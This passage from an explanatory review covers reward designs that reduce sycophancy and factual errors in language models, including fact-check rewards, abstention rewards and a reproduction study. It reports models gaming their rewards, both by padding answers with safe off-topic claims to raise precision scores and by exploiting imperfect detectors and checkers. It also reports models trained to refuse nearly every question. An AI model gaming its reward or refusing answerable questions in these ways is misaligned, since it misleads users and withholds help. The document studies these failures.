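The correction that Shapira and colleagues derive for sycophancy is aimed more directly at facts. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they replace the reward with

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

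$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

Here $M_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(br)$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its other answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.4 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.4, which exactly cancels the difference.

In general, the penalty depends on the optimisation pressure $b$. In the earlier example, where flattering answers score 1, one correction in twenty scores 3 and the other corrections score 0, the penalty is 0.33 at $b = 1$. It is zero at $b = 2$, because training at that pressure already favours the few excellent corrections.

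Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the policy closest to the result of uncorrected training, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the model learns from the raters' other preferences. But the correction only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that starts out endorsing a false belief 30% of the time may still do so 30% of the time after corrected training. A developer could lower the rate with a larger penalty, though this would move the model further from what raters preferred.

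Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. The researchers therefore also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This prevents agreement from rising on average across those prompts, but it may still rise on some of them.

Either version of the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is much of the original problem. If a developer mistakes a true belief for a false one, the penalty discourages the model from confirming it. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, but an answer can support a belief through selective framing without stating it. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty in training.

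Some evidence suggests that penalties of this kind reduce sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activations, and used it to penalise sycophantic answers. Optimising for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic. A less sycophantic model isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because it can reject a user's false belief and replace it with another falsehood.

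A model could also learn to resist users who are right. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tries to prevent this by splitting the reward into parts. One part rewards holding a position under pressure from the user, and another rewards following the evidence in the prompt. Some training examples reverse that evidence, so always defending the same answer earns less reward. Another part penalises flattery and hedging, but it might also discourage a model from expressing justified doubt. The reward also favours a false answer when the evidence in the prompt is wrong.

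Training can also reduce sycophancy without human labels. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research. Respondents give an answer and predict what others will say, and an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Here, the respondents are several responses from the same model to one question. On one dataset, this reduced sycophancy as much as training on correct answers did, and it also improved accuracy. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well, but the paper doesn't explain why. According to the paper, the method would also preserve errors in a model whose beliefs were wrong. For example, a model that believes people use only 10% of their brains might stop deferring to users on the question but still repeat the myth.

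## Can automatic fact-checking take the place of the human judge?

Automatic checks can replace human preferences on questions with a short answer that someone has already written down. In one experiment, training on such answers cut a model's false answers by more than half, mostly by teaching it to say "I don't know". The evidence for long answers is much weaker. Several papers report large gains, but when independent researchers repeated the training with five methods in 2026, none substantially improved on the original model.

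### From claims to a reward

An automatic fact-checker splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one and has a model decide whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score is usually its factual precision. Developers can use these scores to rank several answers to the same prompt and train on the rankings with DPO, or use them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

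*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used automatic fact-checking to rank a model's answers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split them into claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia article. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims counted as the preferred one. With 45 pairs per person, this gave up to 13,320 comparisons without a human rater.

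A second version of the method doesn't use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. The question has to be specific. If it only asks what Yo-Yo Ma plays, half of the answers might be "cello" and half "basketball", and the score would understate the model's confidence that he plays the cello. The score measures consistency, so it can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

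| Version of Llama 2 7B | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat (RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| Trained on the model's consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

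Training on Wikipedia checks gave an error rate 58% lower than Llama 2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because Meta trained Llama 2-Chat for every kind of request, while Tian and colleagues trained their model for the tasks on which they tested it. When they applied the method to Llama 2-Chat, precision rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. The error rate therefore fell by only about a third on biographies and an eighth on medical questions.

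Paid human annotators confirmed the gains. With the relevant Wikipedia article in front of them, they rated the accuracy of an earlier Llama model's biographies at 58.2% before this training and 84.6% after it. For medical answers, they found a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 from the automatic checker. Both the annotators and the checker relied on Wikipedia, so neither could confirm claims that its articles don't cover.

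### Ranking facts without losing helpfulness

A model trained only on fact checks can become less useful. Lin and colleagues, who showed with Llama 2 how ordinary training adds false claims, therefore fact-checked only answers to prompts that call for facts. Their method, FLAME, has the model classify each prompt, so a request for a brief history of coffee gets a fact check but a request for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't. For factual prompts, the supervised stage uses the pretrained model's own answers instead of human-written ones, to avoid teaching the model claims it has no basis for.

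The preference stage then combines two kinds of comparison. The first is the usual kind, which compares answers by how well they follow the instruction. The second, used only for factual prompts, pairs the model's most accurate answer with its least accurate. Lin and colleagues discarded these factual pairs if the two answers differed much in how well they followed the instruction, so that the model would not learn to give up one quality for the other.

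FLAME raised precision on biographies to 47.9%, from 42.3% with ordinary training. False claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and true ones rose slightly. GPT-4 Turbo preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 51.2% of the time, but that fell to 40.8% when the preference stage used only the factual comparisons. The pretrained model had a precision of 53.1% before this training, so FLAME recovered only about half of the precision that ordinary training had lost.

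In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o mini to mark each answer in an existing preference dataset as factual or not. If the preferred answer is marked false and the rejected one true, they swap the labels. If both answers get the same verdict, the original preference stands, even if the rater chose between two false answers on style.

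The method also gives extra weight to pairs in which a true answer beats a false one. For these pairs, the DPO loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda)\big)$$

Here $m$ is how far training has raised the log-odds of the true answer over the false one, and $\lambda$ is 100 in the main experiments. At $m = 100$, the loss is the same as ordinary DPO's at $m = 0$, so training keeps separating the two answers long after ordinary DPO would have slowed.

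For Qwen3 8B, the share of answers with noticeable factual errors fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, compared with a fall to 30.2% after ordinary DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues report consistent improvement over the starting models across all seven they tried, but for Gemma 2 2B the share rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse.

GPT-4o mini produced both these error rates and the training labels, so a model that had learned to satisfy this judge would look more accurate than it is. Without a search tool, even the larger GPT-4o often missed the planted errors in the test by Findeis and colleagues. TruthfulQA is a more independent check because it has reference answers. On one of its multiple-choice formats, Qwen2.5 14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

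### Rewards from known answers

Checking is much easier when the training data already contains the right answer, because the checker only has to compare two short texts. *TruthRL* uses such data to teach a model to abstain. It gives a correct answer a reward of 1, "I don't know" a reward of 0, and a wrong answer a reward of −1. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards for that question more likely.

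The zero matters because a plain right-or-wrong reward treats an abstention as an error. Suppose the model tries a question twice, abstaining once and inventing an answer once. A right-or-wrong reward gives both attempts −1, so neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0 and the invention −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the model answers correctly instead of inventing an answer, the abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely.

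The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could also read retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut false answers by more than half and still raised the number of correct ones. On questions that hardly any version of the model could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave a false answer nearly every time.

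Without retrieved documents, training with known answers reduced false answers only by teaching the model when to abstain; it added no knowledge. Averaged over four question sets, false answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. RLHF raised false answers to 57.8% in the same test.

A developer can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. In the earlier example with raters who catch every error, the model did better to guess if its chance of being right was above 25% when abstaining earned −0.5, and above 50% when it earned 0. A reward of 0.5 raises the threshold to 75%. In the experiment, as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and false answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. *TruthRL* recommends a reward of 0, but it also measures success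 by scoring an abstention as 0 and an error as −1, which favours that choice. A medical service might reasonably want the more cautious model that a reward of 0.5 produces.

### Rewarding long answers directly

A biography has no single right answer to compare with, so the checker has to find evidence for every claim while the model is training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made this practical by checking the claims in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. They had first found that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, had precision 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this step, on average over six sets of prompts. They suspect that R1's training concentrated on maths and code and neglected facts.

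A reward for precision alone invites short answers, since one safe claim scores 100%. Rewarding detail as well invites irrelevance. In an extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

$$\frac{S}{1+T} \;+\; \lambda\log(1+S) \;+\; \mu\,w$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. The last term is for relevance and quality, where $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the starting model's and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of these terms.

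| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model with the most accurate and detailed answers also had the lowest win rate, because it padded them with true but irrelevant general statements. In an early experiment, a model with little information about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. Adding the relevance term largely solved the problem as measured by win rate, and Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model. A model trained on ranked pairs with DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its answers won only 37.8%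 of the time.

No person checked these results because, the researchers say, human verification was too expensive. They also say the model may have adapted to quirks of the automatic checker, though they used a different version of the checker for testing.

### Five methods, retrained

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested whether such gains persist when other researchers do the training. They tested FLAME, FactGRPO (their name for the method by Chen and colleagues), and three others. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. KnowRL rewards right answers and refusals, and also checks facts in the model's reasoning. FAITH adds an estimate of the model's knowledge to the prompt. The study did not cover the methods of Tian and colleagues or Chaduvula and colleagues, or the three-way reward.

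They first tried to repeat each method in its original setting, and none reproduced completely.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography precision over ordinary training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, gain in factual score after retraining | 24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy of the released model | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
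| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| *FAITH*, average gain in precision without its retrieval stage | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

FactAlign's released model did beat its starting model, by 2.7 points. Its training data included general preference data, which the retrained version left out. The original paper also found a slight loss without that data, so the gain may depend more on including it than on the fact checks.

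KnowRL's accuracy reproduced, but the figure is misleading because it excludes refusals. On 500 questions, the released model refused 93.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. It answered two of the 35 questions it attempted correctly (5.7%), while the starting model answered nine of 449 correctly (2.0%). In four retraining runs, the model ended up refusing almost every question. The reward encourages this because a right answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the chance of being right is $p$, an attempt earns $3p - 1$ on average, which is less than a refusal earns whenever $p$ is below two thirds. A fifth run, which followed the paper's settings and included its supervised stage, did not end up refusing almost everything.

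Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models in the same way. For biographies, a language model first removed claims that didn't answer the prompt. The last column gives the score $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision $P$ with a measure of detail, $R = \min(1, S/20)$, so that a very short answer can't score well.

| Method | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, right | Biographies, precision | Biographies, combined score |
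|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| *FAITH* | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

The "untrained" model was already a chat model but had not been trained with any of the five methods. Only two of the improvements in the table are statistically significant. *FAITH* has the highest precision on biographies because its answers shrank from an average of 274 words to three, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It had been trained on questions with short answers and kept answering briefly when asked for biographies.

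FactGRPO's combined score on biographies rose by a small but significant 0.017. If the measure of detail requires 23 supported claims instead of 20, the gain is no longer significant. FactGRPO also lost 18 points on TruthfulQA and gave more than three times as many wrong answers on SimpleQA, because it abstained less often.

It made little difference whether a method used ranked pairs or reinforcement learning. Most of the change came from the earlier supervised stage. The next stage, which used the fact checks as preferences or rewards, changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points.

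### How true claims can inflate the score

The precision term in FactGRPO's reward, $S/(1+T)$, has an extra 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This gives longer answers an advantage. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, on this term. An answer with 24 out of 30 is equally accurate but scores 24/31, or 0.77. The extra 1 also usefully limits an answer consisting of a single true claim to 0.5.

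Adding claims that are certain to be true raises the reward even more. Suppose the model follows its 8 supported claims out of 10 with seven safe claims about something else. The term rises from 8/11 (0.727) to 15/18 (0.833), a gain of 0.106. The relevance term is worth at most 0.1 in the published settings, so the padded answer scores higher even if it loses the whole relevance reward.

In one run without the relevance term, the model wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Another answer, to a question about Rangi Te Kanawa, switched to the better-known soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

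These examples show that padding raises the reward, but it is less clear how much padding the reward caused. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but off-topic claims, at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. On more general factual prompts, removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision by 15 points, compared with 11 to 13 for the untrained model and the other methods with long answers. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence of causation, because they changed only the reward, and the win rate fell as precision rose.

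### What the reproduction leaves open

The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues was small in scale. They trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model, instead of changing the whole model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, so its weak result is little evidence of what the full training would do. They also ran each method only once on the shared model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

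The shared test put FLAME at a particular disadvantage because FLAME's main idea is to train a model on its own answers, but the test reused answers written by Llama 2 70B. The smaller model may therefore have learned to make claims it had no basis for. FLAME's gain in precision did partly reproduce at the model size it originally used. Together, the results give good reason to doubt that these methods work reliably when other researchers use them, but they don't rule out that fact checks can improve a model.

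The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods with long answers, and the ranking changed, with FactGRPO now significantly better than the untrained model. Replacing the model that graded short answers changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA, though the large losses of FactGRPO and *FAITH* remained. Even in the first step, two passes over the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half of the time.

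Two of the researchers also judged 300 claims by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, the checker agreed with them on 84% of claims. They confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of its rejections. The checker therefore marked many true claims as unsupported, so the precision figures are probably too low. The model that removed irrelevant claims also removed too many relevant ones, as the researchers agreed with only 55% of its removals.

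Wrong rejections matter more in training than in testing. If the checker most often fails to find evidence for obscure facts, its mistakes are systematic, and a model trained on them learns to leave out true but little-documented claims. The same two people agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, so people also have trouble telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

### Reliable checks and what they cost

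*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) studied the checkers separately from any training. Eleven models answered 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media, and the researchers split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim against pages from approved websites. Six language models then did the same task.

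Even when given the text of the right page, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 judged only 74% to 75% of claims correctly. All six models did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. Sonnet 5, for example, judged 67.0% of direct answers and 77.0% of side details correctly. For three of the models, including GPT-5.1, the gap could be due to chance. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.1 and may do better.

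Some models did worse when they had to pick out the relevant page from up to ten. On a measure that averages over three verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information), one open model's score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Seeing the whole answer also misled the four open models. One of them called 54% of claims supported when it saw each claim with the deciding passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and the answer the claim came from, so it would approve nearly every claim if it were used as a reward.

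Human verification is more reliable but expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, who together spent nine minutes on each claim. The answers they checked contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking one answer cost about $85. Chen and colleagues used about 16,000 answers in training, four for each of 4,000 prompts. Having people check them at $85 each would cost about $1.4 million, and more if the answers contained more claims.

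Some human checks cost less. Tian and colleagues cite a project that paid about $2,000 for fact-checkers to annotate 505 biographies, or about $4 each. But those biographies were of people with Wikipedia articles, while Niwa and colleagues' annotators had to work through up to ten web pages per claim. At either price, a developer could afford to have people check a sample of the automatic verdicts, even if checking every answer would cost too much.

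### What people still have to decide

Someone has to supply the known answers. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart patients and to answer questions from the US bar exam. They used the diagnosis codes in hospital records as the right diagnoses, so an error in the records would carry over into the reward. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and, with twice the weight, on whether the evidence supported the model's reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the patient's record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

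Checking against known answers suits exams, diagnoses and short factual questions, and developers can combine it with other checks. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factual score of the model's reasoning steps to a reward for the right final answer. For longer answers, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the facts with a checklist prepared for each question before training. It also uses an ordinary preference reward model to keep the answers readable, so human preferences still shape the style.

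People also decide what counts as evidence. Niwa and colleagues approved 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They left out blogs, because it is often unclear who is responsible for them, and two fact-checking sites, because these might state the verdict. They also had to fix a date for each judgement, since the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. For example, a reward based on last year's tax rules would penalise a model for answering correctly under the current ones.

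Humans also have to decide which claims are relevant, because precision gives every claim the same weight. One question in the Japanese data was whether it is free to call an ambulance. It is, but one model answered that there is normally a fee. If nine correct details about the emergency services had followed, the answer would have had a precision of 90%. Niwa and colleagues' annotators therefore marked which claims answered the question, and only a quarter of the claims did. A developer could use such labels to penalize an error in the direct answer more than an error in a detail, but someone would have to choose how much more.
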